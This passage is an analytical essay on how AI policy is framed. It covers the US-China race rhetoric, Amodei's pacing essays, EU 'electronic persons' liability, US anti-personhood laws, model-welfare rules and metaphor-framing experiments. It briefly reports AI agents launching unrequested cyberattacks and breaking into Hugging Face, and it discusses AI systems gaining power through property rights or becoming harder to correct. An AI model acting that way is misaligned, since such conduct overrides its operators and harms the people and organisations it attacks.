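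All three governments thus wanted more computing power and wider use of AI, whether they spoke of a race or of solidarity. The Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) describes another Chinese plan, which presents work on data, computing power and open-source development as cooperation. These shared aims support the objection that interests rather than words set the general direction of policy. The texts differ more over international institutions. The United States wanted to counter Chinese influence in them, while China proposed a new one based in Shanghai.

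### How a vision becomes a budget

In *Talking AI into Being* (2022), Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach studied earlier AI strategies from China, the United States, France and Germany as sociotechnical imaginaries, visions of a desirable future with institutions behind them. According to *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025), Bareis and Katzenbach found that all four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, usually as the next great step in a history of technological progress. Since nobody knew exactly what AI would bring, the governments argued that their countries needed leadership and public action. Each government then described a future that suited its own politics and economy.

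National AI strategies, unlike speeches, come with funding. Germany's 2018 strategy promised three billion euros by 2025 and at least 100 new professorships. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that such commitments produce a "lock-in", because investments have to yield returns and promises have to be kept. The new professors train students who need laboratories, and ministers who have announced a national effort do not want to explain why they stopped it. A later government may therefore have to keep funding the strategy even if it no longer believes in the race.

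This account plausibly explains how a vision can outlast the people who proposed it, but it gives less support to the claim that the vision came first. Governments write strategies partly to justify spending that ministries and firms already want. A German government worried about its car industry might have paid for the professorships under a less ambitious name. A better test would be to find a country that dropped the vision and check whether its budget changed.

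### Talking about a race before there is one

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), by the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, argued that the rhetoric of a race is dangerous even if no race exists. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. People who believe this and fear that they are losing have little patience for discussing how to use the technology well, and they are reluctant to talk to the other side. They may also bring about the race they fear. If one government announces that it intends to win, its rival has a reason to speed up, and the first government can then cite the rival's haste as proof that it was right.

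Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought a real race would be worse than talk of one, because it would tempt developers to neglect safety and might lead to armed conflict. They thought even winning would be dangerous if it left one group with enormous power. They proposed describing AI as a shared effort to solve common problems, and asked researchers to do so publicly.

The "missile gap" shows how a mistaken belief about a race can affect policy. In the late 1950s, American politicians claimed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and Kennedy campaigned on the claim in 1960. By the autumn of 1961, American intelligence had found that the Soviets had only a handful. The United States still deployed about a thousand Minuteman missiles, and the Soviets eventually built a comparable force. The mistaken belief probably helped to start the build-up, but it cannot explain why the Americans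 continued after they knew the truth. The air force and the arms manufacturers had their own reasons for wanting missiles.

### The rivalry is real

Officials who speak of a race can argue that the word describes real competition. American and Chinese developers release competing models within months of each other, and both countries' armed forces want the technology. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. The companies compete just as hard for customers, staff and investors. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share prospectus described a path to a value above $2 trillion while warning that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

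The case for calling AI development a race is most persuasive if the winner's lead could be permanent. AI systems now do a growing share of the work of building their successors. If each generation speeds up work on the next, a lead of a few months could grow into a gap that no rival can close, which would amount to a finish line. A government that believed this and avoided the word "race" would be misleading its citizens. And if the more careful country slows down alone, the less careful one may build the most powerful systems first, a danger that would remain even if Washington changed its vocabulary.

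This answers the accuracy claim fairly well, at least for anyone who thinks the lead could become permanent. It is a weaker answer to the selection claim. Two countries that are nearly level in AI development, and both at risk of losing control of what they build, have reason to hurry but also reason to agree on limits. People who talk about a race focus on the gap between the countries and tend to forget the danger they share. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over his fears about AI, made this point in September 2026. He hoped that Chinese developers facing the same problems would agree to a "mutual slowing".

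### What people in seven countries preferred

Despite years of official talk about winning, the American public does not seem to put speed first. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents saw pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and chose the one they preferred. The proposals varied in whether they favoured innovation or safety, put governments or companies in charge, and set national or international rules.

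Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it favoured safety, a difference about four times as large as those for the other two features. Americans had one of the strongest preferences for safety. Respondents in China also tended to prefer it, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

People in five of the seven countries surveyed preferred international AI rules to national ones, but Americans had no clear preference and the Chinese preferred national rules. Lundgren and Tallberg link this to the two countries' positions as the leading AI powers. Citizens may be responding to a real rivalry, or they may have adopted their leaders' way of talking about it. The survey cannot separate these explanations because it asked everyone identically worded questions.

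### Visions from the companies

Companies also describe the future in ways that might discourage people from asking how fast it should arrive. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) examines two essays from autumn 2024 about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most mental tasks that people can. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote about a thousand words of confident prediction, while Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote about ten thousand with many qualifications. Barkett finds the same structure in both essays: each man denies being a prophet but then prophesies, admits to risks within a generally hopeful story, treats AGI as the next stage of history, and implies that companies like his are indispensable.

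On this account, the possibility of developing AGI at a different pace never comes up, so nobody has to argue against it. Barkett anticipates the objection that the essays are only meant to impress investors and reassure regulators. He calls that reading incomplete, because a chief executive who writes about the fate of civilisation also helps to create the role of authorised steward, and the company then has an interest in keeping that role. Two essays are not much evidence for this claim, and Barkett acknowledges that close reading cannot show whether audiences were persuaded.

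Oldenburg and Papyshev compare three texts about the risks of AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects advanced AI to destroy humanity unless governments intervene, wants an international halt or strict controls. The investor Marc Andreessen regards regulation as a threat to progress. The Distributed AI Research Institute is concerned with present harms to marginalised people and would refuse some systems outright. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three outlooks make the course of technology seem fixed, which narrows the range of policies people take seriously. They recommend pragmatism instead.

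Their own summaries do not entirely support this. A group that wants an "off switch" for AI must think that people can still turn it off, and a group that would refuse harmful systems does not think those systems are inevitable. The study also uses a single text to represent each school of thought. It shows that people with different fears recommend different policies, but it does not examine whether any of the texts influenced a government.

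### The proposal to slow down

In September 2026, less than two years after the essays that Barkett studied, Amodei himself proposed a different pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed with him. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of AI agents had recently carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He wanted independent evaluators inside every leading company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at agreement with China. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

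Trump answered the next day that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, accepted the need for "some guardrails" but did not want the country to lose its edge. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) made the same objection in its headline. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, instead told the companies that they could agree not to build superintelligence if they did not want it. His suggestion implied that competitors in the race were free to stop, even though the administration considered winning non-negotiable.

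Beijing also treated the proposal as a move in the race. Amodei had asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry called the essay further proof that America sought "technological hegemony in AI". Chinese researchers said Amodei wanted cooperation and containment at once. One of them, Liu Shaoshan, observed that when people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". The ministry would presumably have objected to the chip restrictions however they were described, but Liu was drawing a conclusion from the language itself.

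In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that a commercial race was dangerous but asked why one of the competitors should set the speed. He noted that Anthropic was winning at the time and that all its proposals would benefit it. He argued that evaluators with desks at the company might hope to be hired there, whereas bank supervisors have some power because the government requires banks to admit them.

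The government's response left the companies in charge. At the end of September, six of them signed a White House accord on outside evaluation and board oversight. Basu summarises the accord as an instruction to the companies to press ahead and police themselves. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage.

### Six weeks in November

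On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also outlines a law that would require evaluators and let the government block dangerous models, which partly answers Karpf's objection. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) presents the essay as a sequel to Amodei's September call for a slowdown.

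Amodei defended the delay by comparing it with the gaps between competitors. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. By that measure, Anthropic was giving up an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China.

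Anthropic was probably giving up much less. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. If he is right, the delay is not much of a sacrifice or a gift to China. But people who judge the delay by lost position leave out what the company does with the time. Amodei said the purpose was to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, and six weeks of work on those problems could be worth a good deal even if the model's abilities arrive almost on time.

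Lifland expects more from another of Amodei's proposals, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly better model to improve its successors. He estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period as an experiment.

### Whether "pace" leaves the race

The word "pacing" still implies a race, since runners pace themselves to finish a long race in a good time. Amodei mostly uses it that way. He rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he promised in September that coordinated pacing would preserve the American lead. He also speaks of a "race to the bottom", in which commercial pressure makes companies careless, and a "race to the top", in which they copy one another's good practices. He says the race to the top works partly through recruitment,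 so he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so encourages others to run both races.

Even critics who want far more delay take the rival country into account. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If that failed, he would have America continue "as slowly as possible without losing to China". The rivalry would then limit how much delay he could recommend, even if he thought safety required more.

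Amodei calls the waiting period a "speed limit", which departs further from the race metaphor. Speed limits apply on public roads, where drivers have different destinations and nobody wins by arriving first. A legislator who thinks of AI this way will ask what speed is safe and who will enforce the limit. Governments are familiar with both questions, but an American limit would not bind AI developers in China.

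Talk of winning has not ruled out every agreement between the United States and China. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the two countries took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. By early October, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), Trump was refusing to go further. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, while competing in missiles and racing to the Moon.

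## "Electronic persons": a proposal for robot liability that was dropped

Officials began to call AI development a race without anyone having to approve the word, whereas the term "electronic persons" went through the European Parliament. In February 2017, Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to study whether the most advanced robots should one day have the legal status of persons, so that they could owe money to people they injure. Experts criticized the idea, the Commission did not take it up, and in October 2020 Parliament declared it unnecessary.

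### What a legal person is

In law, a person is anyone or anything that can hold legal rights and duties. Human beings are "natural persons", while a company is a "legal person". Suppose three friends put €20,000 into a limited company and open a bakery. If its oven sets fire to the shop next door, the neighbour sues the company, which pays from its own money and insurance. The friends may lose their €20,000 but will usually keep their houses. Treating the company as a legal person does not imply that it has feelings or should vote. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a critique of recent American bills, notes that companies can own property and sign contracts without having every right that people have.

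Lawyers have called companies persons for so long that the word is hardly a metaphor any more. "Electronic person" was new, and it could suggest something like a company or something like a human being. Much of the argument that followed depended on which meaning people had in mind.

### The gap that Parliament saw

The proposal came from Parliament's legal affairs committee, where Mady Delvaux of Luxembourg presented a draft, *recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016). The final resolution, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), opens with Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion and the Golem of Prague, but its argument about liability is more technical. Under the existing rules, someone harmed by a robot could usually claim compensation from a person who should have foreseen and prevented the harm, or from the manufacturer if the robot was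 defective. A robot that keeps learning after its sale may do something nobody foresaw, and the victim may be unable to prove a defect. Members of Parliament feared that in such cases nobody would have to pay.

They used the word "autonomy" to move from this problem to the idea of robots as persons. They defined a robot's autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out "independently of external control or influence", and added that it was "of a purely technological nature". But they reasoned that growing autonomy makes it harder to treat robots as "simple tools", and asked whether the law needed a new category for them. Gransche warns against moving from one sense of "autonomous" to another in this way. A guard dog also acts without instructions, and many legal systems simply make its owner pay when it bites someone.

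The resolution mentions a simpler remedy, strict liability. Under it, victims have to prove only that they suffered damage and that the robot's harmful functioning caused it, even if no one could have foreseen the harm.

Members asked the Commission to study six options. Five concerned compulsory insurance, compensation funds, limited liability for people who paid into a fund, and a public register of robots. The sixth was that the most sophisticated robots might, in the long run, have "the status of electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Members wrote that, for the time being, responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot".

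### One accident under three descriptions

Suppose a supermarket buys a delivery robot. After some months, it learns to save time by cutting across the pavement beside a bus stop, where it knocks a woman down and breaks her hip. Her losses come to €60,000.

If the robot is a product, she claims compensation from the manufacturer. Under the EU's 1985 directive on defective products, she does not have to show that anyone was careless, but she must prove that the robot was defective and that the defect injured her. The manufacturer can avoid paying if it convinces the court that the robot was sound when it left the factory and learned the harmful behavior later.

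If the robot is an agent of its owner, the supermarket pays, much as it would if one of its delivery drivers had hit her. In many countries, employers must pay for their employees' wrongs even if they chose and supervised them carefully. But a court would ordinarily ask first whether the driver had been careless, and it is not obvious what counts as carelessness in a robot.

If the robot is a person, it owes her the €60,000 itself. It has no wages or savings, so it can pay only with money that others have given it. Suppose the manufacturer and the supermarket have paid €50,000 into a fund for the robot. She collects that sum, perhaps quickly and without a dispute about defects, but she is still €10,000 short unless the law also lets her claim from the manufacturer or the supermarket.

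| Description of the robot | Who owes the €60,000 | How the woman might go unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| Product | The manufacturer | She cannot prove a defect that existed at the time of sale |
| Agent of its owner | The supermarket | The court finds nothing wrongful in what the robot did, or the supermarket is insolvent |
| Person | The robot, from its fund | The fund is too small |

Even under the third description, the manufacturer and the supermarket provide the money. Personhood changes when they pay and may limit how much, just as the bakery's owners can lose only what they invested. Parliament recognised the risk of a shortfall and stated that, except for damage to property, victims should not receive less only because a machine caused the harm. Meeting that principle would have required a larger fund or another party liable for the rest.

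The law can also combine these descriptions, for example by letting the woman claim from both the manufacturer and the supermarket. Lawmakers choose among the descriptions by deciding who should pay. That is a separate question from whom the public would blame if a newspaper called the robot a tool or an agent.

### The open letter of 2018

Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois, wrote an open letter against the idea in March 2018, according to the RENFORCE Blog (2018). Euronews (2018) reported that more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law, medicine and ethics had signed it. They called the proposed status "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic" and said that science fiction and sensational announcements had distorted Parliament's view of robots. A few months earlier, Saudi Arabia had announced that it was granting citizenship to Sophia, a talking humanoid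 robot. The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction* adds that the experts thought Parliament understood only superficially how unpredictable robots are and how they learn. The article describes the proposal as shifting responsibility from the owner or manufacturer to the robot.

The letter's legal argument is that none of the existing models of a person suits a robot. In the passage that Gizmodo quotes, the experts write that a robot modelled on a natural person would hold human rights, including rights to dignity, pay and citizenship, which would conflict with the rights of actual people. They reject the company as a model because a company has human beings who represent and direct it. They reject the trust, a common-law arrangement for managing property, for a similar reason.

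The first objection is weak. Parliament had proposed a specific status for paying damages, and legislators can grant the right to hold money without granting citizenship. The objection about companies is much stronger. A company's directors decide what it does and can learn from a fine, whereas a robot's fund may run out without anything changing in the robot or the firm that made it. The people best able to prevent the next accident might have less reason to do so if their liability were limited.

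Industry leaders were among those who signed the letter against electronic persons, even though manufacturers might have welcomed limited liability. They may have worried more about being associated with science fiction, or about the other rules that might follow, than about the occasional claim for damages.

### Personhood as a legal device

Defenders of legal personhood reply that lawmakers can grant it wherever it is convenient, whatever the recipient's internal nature. In March 2017, a month after the European Parliament's vote, New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person and provided for two people to act on its behalf. A robot could also have human representatives, which partly answers the letter's objection about companies.

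After Parliament turned against the idea, Papakonstantinou and de Hert (2020) argued in *Refusing to award legal personality to AI* that it had made the wrong choice. They asked when a new technology needs new law and when patches to existing law are enough. The product and agent descriptions are patches. Each was made for something else, and the woman at the bus stop would have problems where it fits robots badly.

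The researchers Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have since argued that it could be useful to let advanced AI systems own property and make contracts. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) explains the reasoning. An AI agent needs money or computing power to pursue its own goals. If a court could take these away, the agent might have a reason to obey the law, whether or not it was conscious. This goes beyond the 2017 proposal, which was about compensating victims, by trying to influence what the machine does. The approach would make little sense for the delivery robot, which has no goals of its own to spend money on.

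The same article warns that a capable system could use its property rights to gain wealth and power at people's expense, and that a company might copy one system into many legal persons. It is also unclear how much the threat of losing assets would influence a machine. The article concludes that today's language models probably should not have legal personhood, but that the harder cases deserve study before anyone rules it out.

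### Parliament changes its mind

The Commission published its AI strategy in April 2018, shortly after the open letter, and did not propose electronic persons. Parliament returned to the subject in October 2020, when it adopted the resolution *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. The resolution states that harm involving AI is "nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with the systems", and that it is therefore "not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems".

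Members still saw the gap they had described in 2017 and accepted that it might be impossible to trace a particular harmful act to a particular human decision. They now proposed to solve this by making everyone who creates, maintains or controls the risk liable. They dropped the comparison to a person and instead compared the system's operator to a car owner, who is responsible for a danger because he or she controls it.

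This comparison would help the woman with the broken hip. Members wanted to make the business that uses a system and the business that continuously runs its software each liable for the full amount. She could claim the whole €60,000 from whichever was easier to sue, and the two could then divide it according to how much control each had. She would not need to prove fault if the system was on a list of high-risk systems, and for other systems the operator would have to show that it had taken proper care.

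This version dropped the electronic person but kept much of the 2017 plan, including compulsory insurance for high-risk systems, a ceiling on compensation, and special funds for exceptional cases. This suggests that the financial arrangements never depended on the term "electronic person". The question of electronic personhood was now closed in Brussels. Members also suggested replacing the ambiguous term "AI" with "automated decision-making", but the Commission kept "artificial intelligence" when it drafted the AI Act.

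### Software as a product

In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI liability directive for claims based on fault, a different approach from Parliament's. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused what the system did. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

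The other half of the plan became law. The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products put on the market after that date. The directive counters much of the manufacturer's defence in the bus stop example. Its introductory recitals state that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Courts may also presume a defect if one seems likely and the technology makes it excessively difficult for the victim to prove.

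Germany is ready for the change, but Austria is not. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reports that Germany's new law will cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December and let consumers claim for lost data. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that as of 4 December the Austrian government had not put a bill before parliament. Since a directive generally binds private companies only through national law, Austrian victims may have to wait. Januschewsky, who is about to release an app, thinks the new rules matter more than the AI Act to small firms that build software, partly because they can be liable for faulty updates and missing security updates.

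Calling AI a product leaves out some harms. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for injuries to people, but not for money the agent loses. A customer whose agent loses money on an investment, or a job applicant whom a system unfairly rejects, would have to rely on a contract or prove fault. The withdrawn directive would have made fault easier to prove. The product description may be accurate and still exclude these victims, as the selection claim would predict, but the Commission knew about them and had drafted a second law for them.

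In October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, which people call dangerous junk and hold the manufacturer liable for. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provided a full set of rules. By then OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. These agents were much closer than any delivery robot to the autonomous machines discussed in 2017. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded by suggesting a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Nobody in this debate seems to have proposed that the agents, rather than the companies, should pay.

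### American laws against AI persons

American legislators have gone further and tried to prevent later proposals for AI persons. AI Frontiers counts such bills in 12 states since 2022. Four have become law, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. AI systems had no legal rights in these states anyway, so the laws mainly stop judges from recognising any.

The early laws had little to do with AI. Idaho's legislators were mainly concerned about activists who wanted rights for animals and nature, and they added AI to the list of exclusions. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports a similar response in Washington State. After voters in the city of Everett gave the Snohomish River legal rights in November 2024, Representative Hunter Abell proposed a bill against what he called "a radical, anti-development agenda". It would deny legal status to 11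 categories, including AI, atmospheric gases, astronomical objects and the weather. Legislators in South Carolina and Missouri used the same list.

Later bills focus on AI itself, and liability is often one of the reasons for them. In Oklahoma, Representative Cody Maynard said AI should have no more rights than a hammer, as quoted in Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. He also gave the example of a self-driving car crash, after which he wanted to make sure "companies can't shift off any accidents onto the AI", according to Kiowa County Press' *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*. The House passed his bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, but HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that it stalled in the Senate. In Kentucky, the Democrat Adrielle Camuel has proposed barring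 anyone from using AI as a shield from criminal liability, according to *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026).

The Tennessee bill's sponsors had broader concerns. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions companies that had named robots as chief executives and candidates who wanted to run chatbots for public office. The law changed the state's definitions. According to FastDemocracy's summary, it was enacted in April 2026 and excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine" from the definition of "person".

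Maynard and the European experts of 2018 both feared that companies would blame their machines. But a law that only denies machines personhood does not decide who pays. The Oklahoma crash victim would still need to know whether to sue the carmaker, the software developer or the owner, and AI Frontiers notes that American law has not settled whether AI is a product, a service or something else. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* argues that courts can already hold several parties responsible and that a ban adds nothing. That may be a little unfair to Maynard, since a ban would at least stop a company from trying to blame its machine.

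Some legislators also tie the word "person" to being human, which would exclude companies. According to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, representatives in Idaho and Utah defined personhood in terms of genetics, although both states recognise corporations as persons.

Ohio's House Bill 469 would go beyond legal status and declare that no AI system has "consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings". Its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, based his confidence on the doctrine that only humans bear God's image, and added that a donkey that could speak would still not be human. Trau (2026) reported in November, in *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*, that the state's AI bills were unlikely to pass before the December deadline. A legislature can decide who may own property, because ownership exists by law, but it cannot decide whether a machine is conscious.

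### Whether anyone can be cruel to a model

The question of machine consciousness came up in October 2026, when Anthropic announced that from 12 November it would ban customers from "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models. Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026) reports that the ban applies only in extreme cases and does not cover ordinary frustration, dark themes in fiction, or research. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's work on AI, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer.

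Anthropic does not claim he is wrong. It has called its model's moral status "deeply uncertain", so it does not know whether what it has banned is literally "cruel". In April its researchers reported structures inside a model that resemble representations of emotions and influence its behavior, but cautioned that this does not show whether the model feels anything. The Regulatory Review also cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 25 to 30 percent for the chance that AI would have inner experiences of some kind within ten years.

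This makes the accuracy claim unusually hard to judge. Lawyers could test whether a model had memorised song lyrics by asking it for them, and researchers could ask drivers what they took "Autopilot" to mean. But a chatbot's statement that it is in pain is weak evidence, because the chatbot may only be repeating how people write about pain. Anthropic can defend the ban as a precaution, since few customers lose anything by it. Critics quoted by The Regulatory Review suspect that companies encourage uncertainty about consciousness to avoid oversight.

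The ban does not make Anthropic's models persons or depend on their becoming persons. Most countries punish cruelty to animals while treating animals as property. A law like Tennessee's would not stop Anthropic from setting conditions for the use of its products.

Suleyman's second objection does not depend on the first. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake* (2026) reports that he called protecting model welfare "very dangerous", arguing that models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control. People in the other disputes worried about how a word would influence voters, judges or drivers, while Suleyman worries about how it will influence the model itself, which is possible because developers train language models on text. His objection applies more to what developers teach a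 model than to a rule about customers. Researchers could test it by training otherwise identical models, some on texts that affirm that their welfare matters and others on texts that deny it, and comparing how readily each accepts correction.

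## Experiments on whether wording changes opinions about AI

To test whether wording changes opinions, psychologists randomly assign people to different wordings, as the insurers' institute did with the names of driver-assistance systems, and ask everyone the same questions. This approximates the comparison researchers can make by training two copies of a model on different texts.

### A beast or a virus in Addison

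The best-known experiments on whether wording changes opinions are about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students at two Californian universities a paragraph about Addison, an invented city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city and lurking in every neighbourhood, and half that it was a virus infecting the city and plaguing every neighbourhood. The rest of the paragraph was the same for both groups and consisted mostly of figures, which showed that reported crimes had risen from 46,177 in 2004 to more than 55,000 in 2007, and murders from 330 to over 500. The students then wrote down what they thought Addison should do.

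Thibodeau and Boroditsky had already asked 28 other people what a city should do about a real beast or a real virus. Those people wanted the city to hunt down the beast and kill or cage it, or to find the source of the virus and stop it spreading. The students' answers about crime showed a similar pattern. Of those who read about a beast, 74 percent proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher penalties, compared with 56 percent of those who read about a virus. The others proposed reforms such as better schools or a stronger economy. Only 3 percent of the students named the metaphor as the part of the report that influenced them most. Most chose the crime figures, which were the same for everyone.

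In further experiments with adults recruited online, changing one word in the first sentence, so that it called crime a "beast" or a "virus", produced a similar gap, 71 percent against 54. The gap vanished when people gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report containing neither word, so the words mattered only as descriptions of crime. In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013), people chose from a list of policies instead of inventing their own, and the metaphor still influenced them. It influenced those who could not remember it as much as those who could.

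These findings fit the argument about metaphor well. People drew a policy from a comparison without noticing. In 2011, Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported that a single metaphor could affect people's proposals more than being a Democrat or a Republican did.

### Four experiments that found no effect

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, pointed out that the original studies had not compared the two metaphors with a neutral description of crime, and so could not show whether "beast" makes readers harsher or "virus" makes them more lenient. They added a version that called crime a "problem". They also suspected that other phrases in the report, such as one about the city's weakened "defense systems", reinforced the metaphor, so they wrote a second set of versions without those phrases. Readers ranked five policies: street patrols,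 prison sentences, neighbourhood watches, education, and welfare and jobs.

The first experiment was in Dutch and moved the story to the real city of Almere. The second and third were in English, with American readers. Each of the three had about 250 participants, and the metaphor made no detectable difference in any of them. Because samples of that size can easily miss a small effect, Steen and colleagues ran a fourth experiment with 1,026 people. They scored each person from 0 to 2 by counting how many of their two favourite policies involved enforcement. The averages were 1.05 for "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem".

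In the first two experiments, Steen and colleagues also asked for people's preferences before the reading. Afterwards, people leaned more towards enforcement whichever word they had read. Among the Americans, the average score rose from 0.75 to 1.15. Steen and colleagues concluded that reading about rising crime had changed people's preferences and the metaphor had not. The before-and-after comparison is slightly unfair, since the first question was about large cities in general and the second was about one city in the middle of a crime wave.

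### The argument over neighbourhood watches

In their reply, *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015), the original researchers attributed the conflicting results to how one of the five policies, neighbourhood watches, was classified. On a scale from 0 for pure reform to 100 for pure enforcement, people had given neighbourhood watches an average rating of 59 in 2011 but 37 in 2014. The researchers suggested that news about race and policing in those years might have changed how Americans saw the policy. Steen and colleagues had followed the older ratings and counted neighbourhood watches as enforcement. Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted them as reform and looked only at each person's first choice. They then found that readers of "beast" in Steen and colleagues' fourth experiment were about five percentage points more likely to choose enforcement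 than readers of "virus". They found almost the same gap in a new experiment of their own.

Reclassifying an answer after seeing the data is risky, because a researcher with enough freedom can usually find a way of counting that gives the expected result. Here, the direction of the result depended on the classification. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky combined the two sets of data and used the old classification, readers of "virus" appeared to favour enforcement more than readers of "beast" did. But they also ran an experiment that avoided this problem, in which 521 people chose between street patrols and school reform. Of those who had read "beast", 61.0 percent chose patrols, compared with 53.4 percent of those who had read "virus". If the words had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about four times in a hundred.

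If a hundred people read "beast" instead of "virus", about eight more of them would choose patrols, less than half the 18-point gap in the first study. In the experiment that found this eight-point difference, 71 percent of Republicans and 49 percent of Democrats chose patrols, so party made nearly three times as much difference as the metaphor. These figures cast doubt on the claim that a metaphor can outweigh party, though they are consistent with the metaphor having a smaller effect.

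In *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, Christmann and Göhring (2016) asked 115 students and graduates the original open question. They found the expected difference among people who clearly favoured one kind of remedy, but only with a test that looks for a difference in one direction. When they included the many mixed answers, as in the original procedure, the difference was no longer significant.

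### Averages across many metaphors

Experiments have also covered topics other than crime. *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) is a meta-analysis of experiments from 2000 to 2017 on political messages. A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. This one included dissertations and conference papers because journals tend to publish studies that found an effect, so an average of published work alone is usually too high. Earlier overviews had concluded that metaphors persuade people more than literal wording does.

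Brugman and colleagues distinguished metaphorical words from metaphorical ideas, which earlier overviews had not done. A journalist can describe the euro crisis with words from war, such as "under fire" and "casualties", but can also treat an election as a race without any racing words, by reporting who is ahead. Similarly, an article that counts how many months China is behind the United States treats AI as a race with or without the word "race", so deleting the word would change very little.

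Their rules for including studies also limit what such an average can show about the dispute over crime. Studies had to compare a metaphor with a non-metaphorical message, so Steen's four experiments qualified and Thibodeau and Boroditsky's first study did not. Such an average shows whether metaphors persuade people more than plain words do. But the argument about technology is mostly about which rival metaphor to use, such as a highway or an organism, and two metaphors may each be persuasive and push people in opposite directions.

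### Who gets the credit for a portrait

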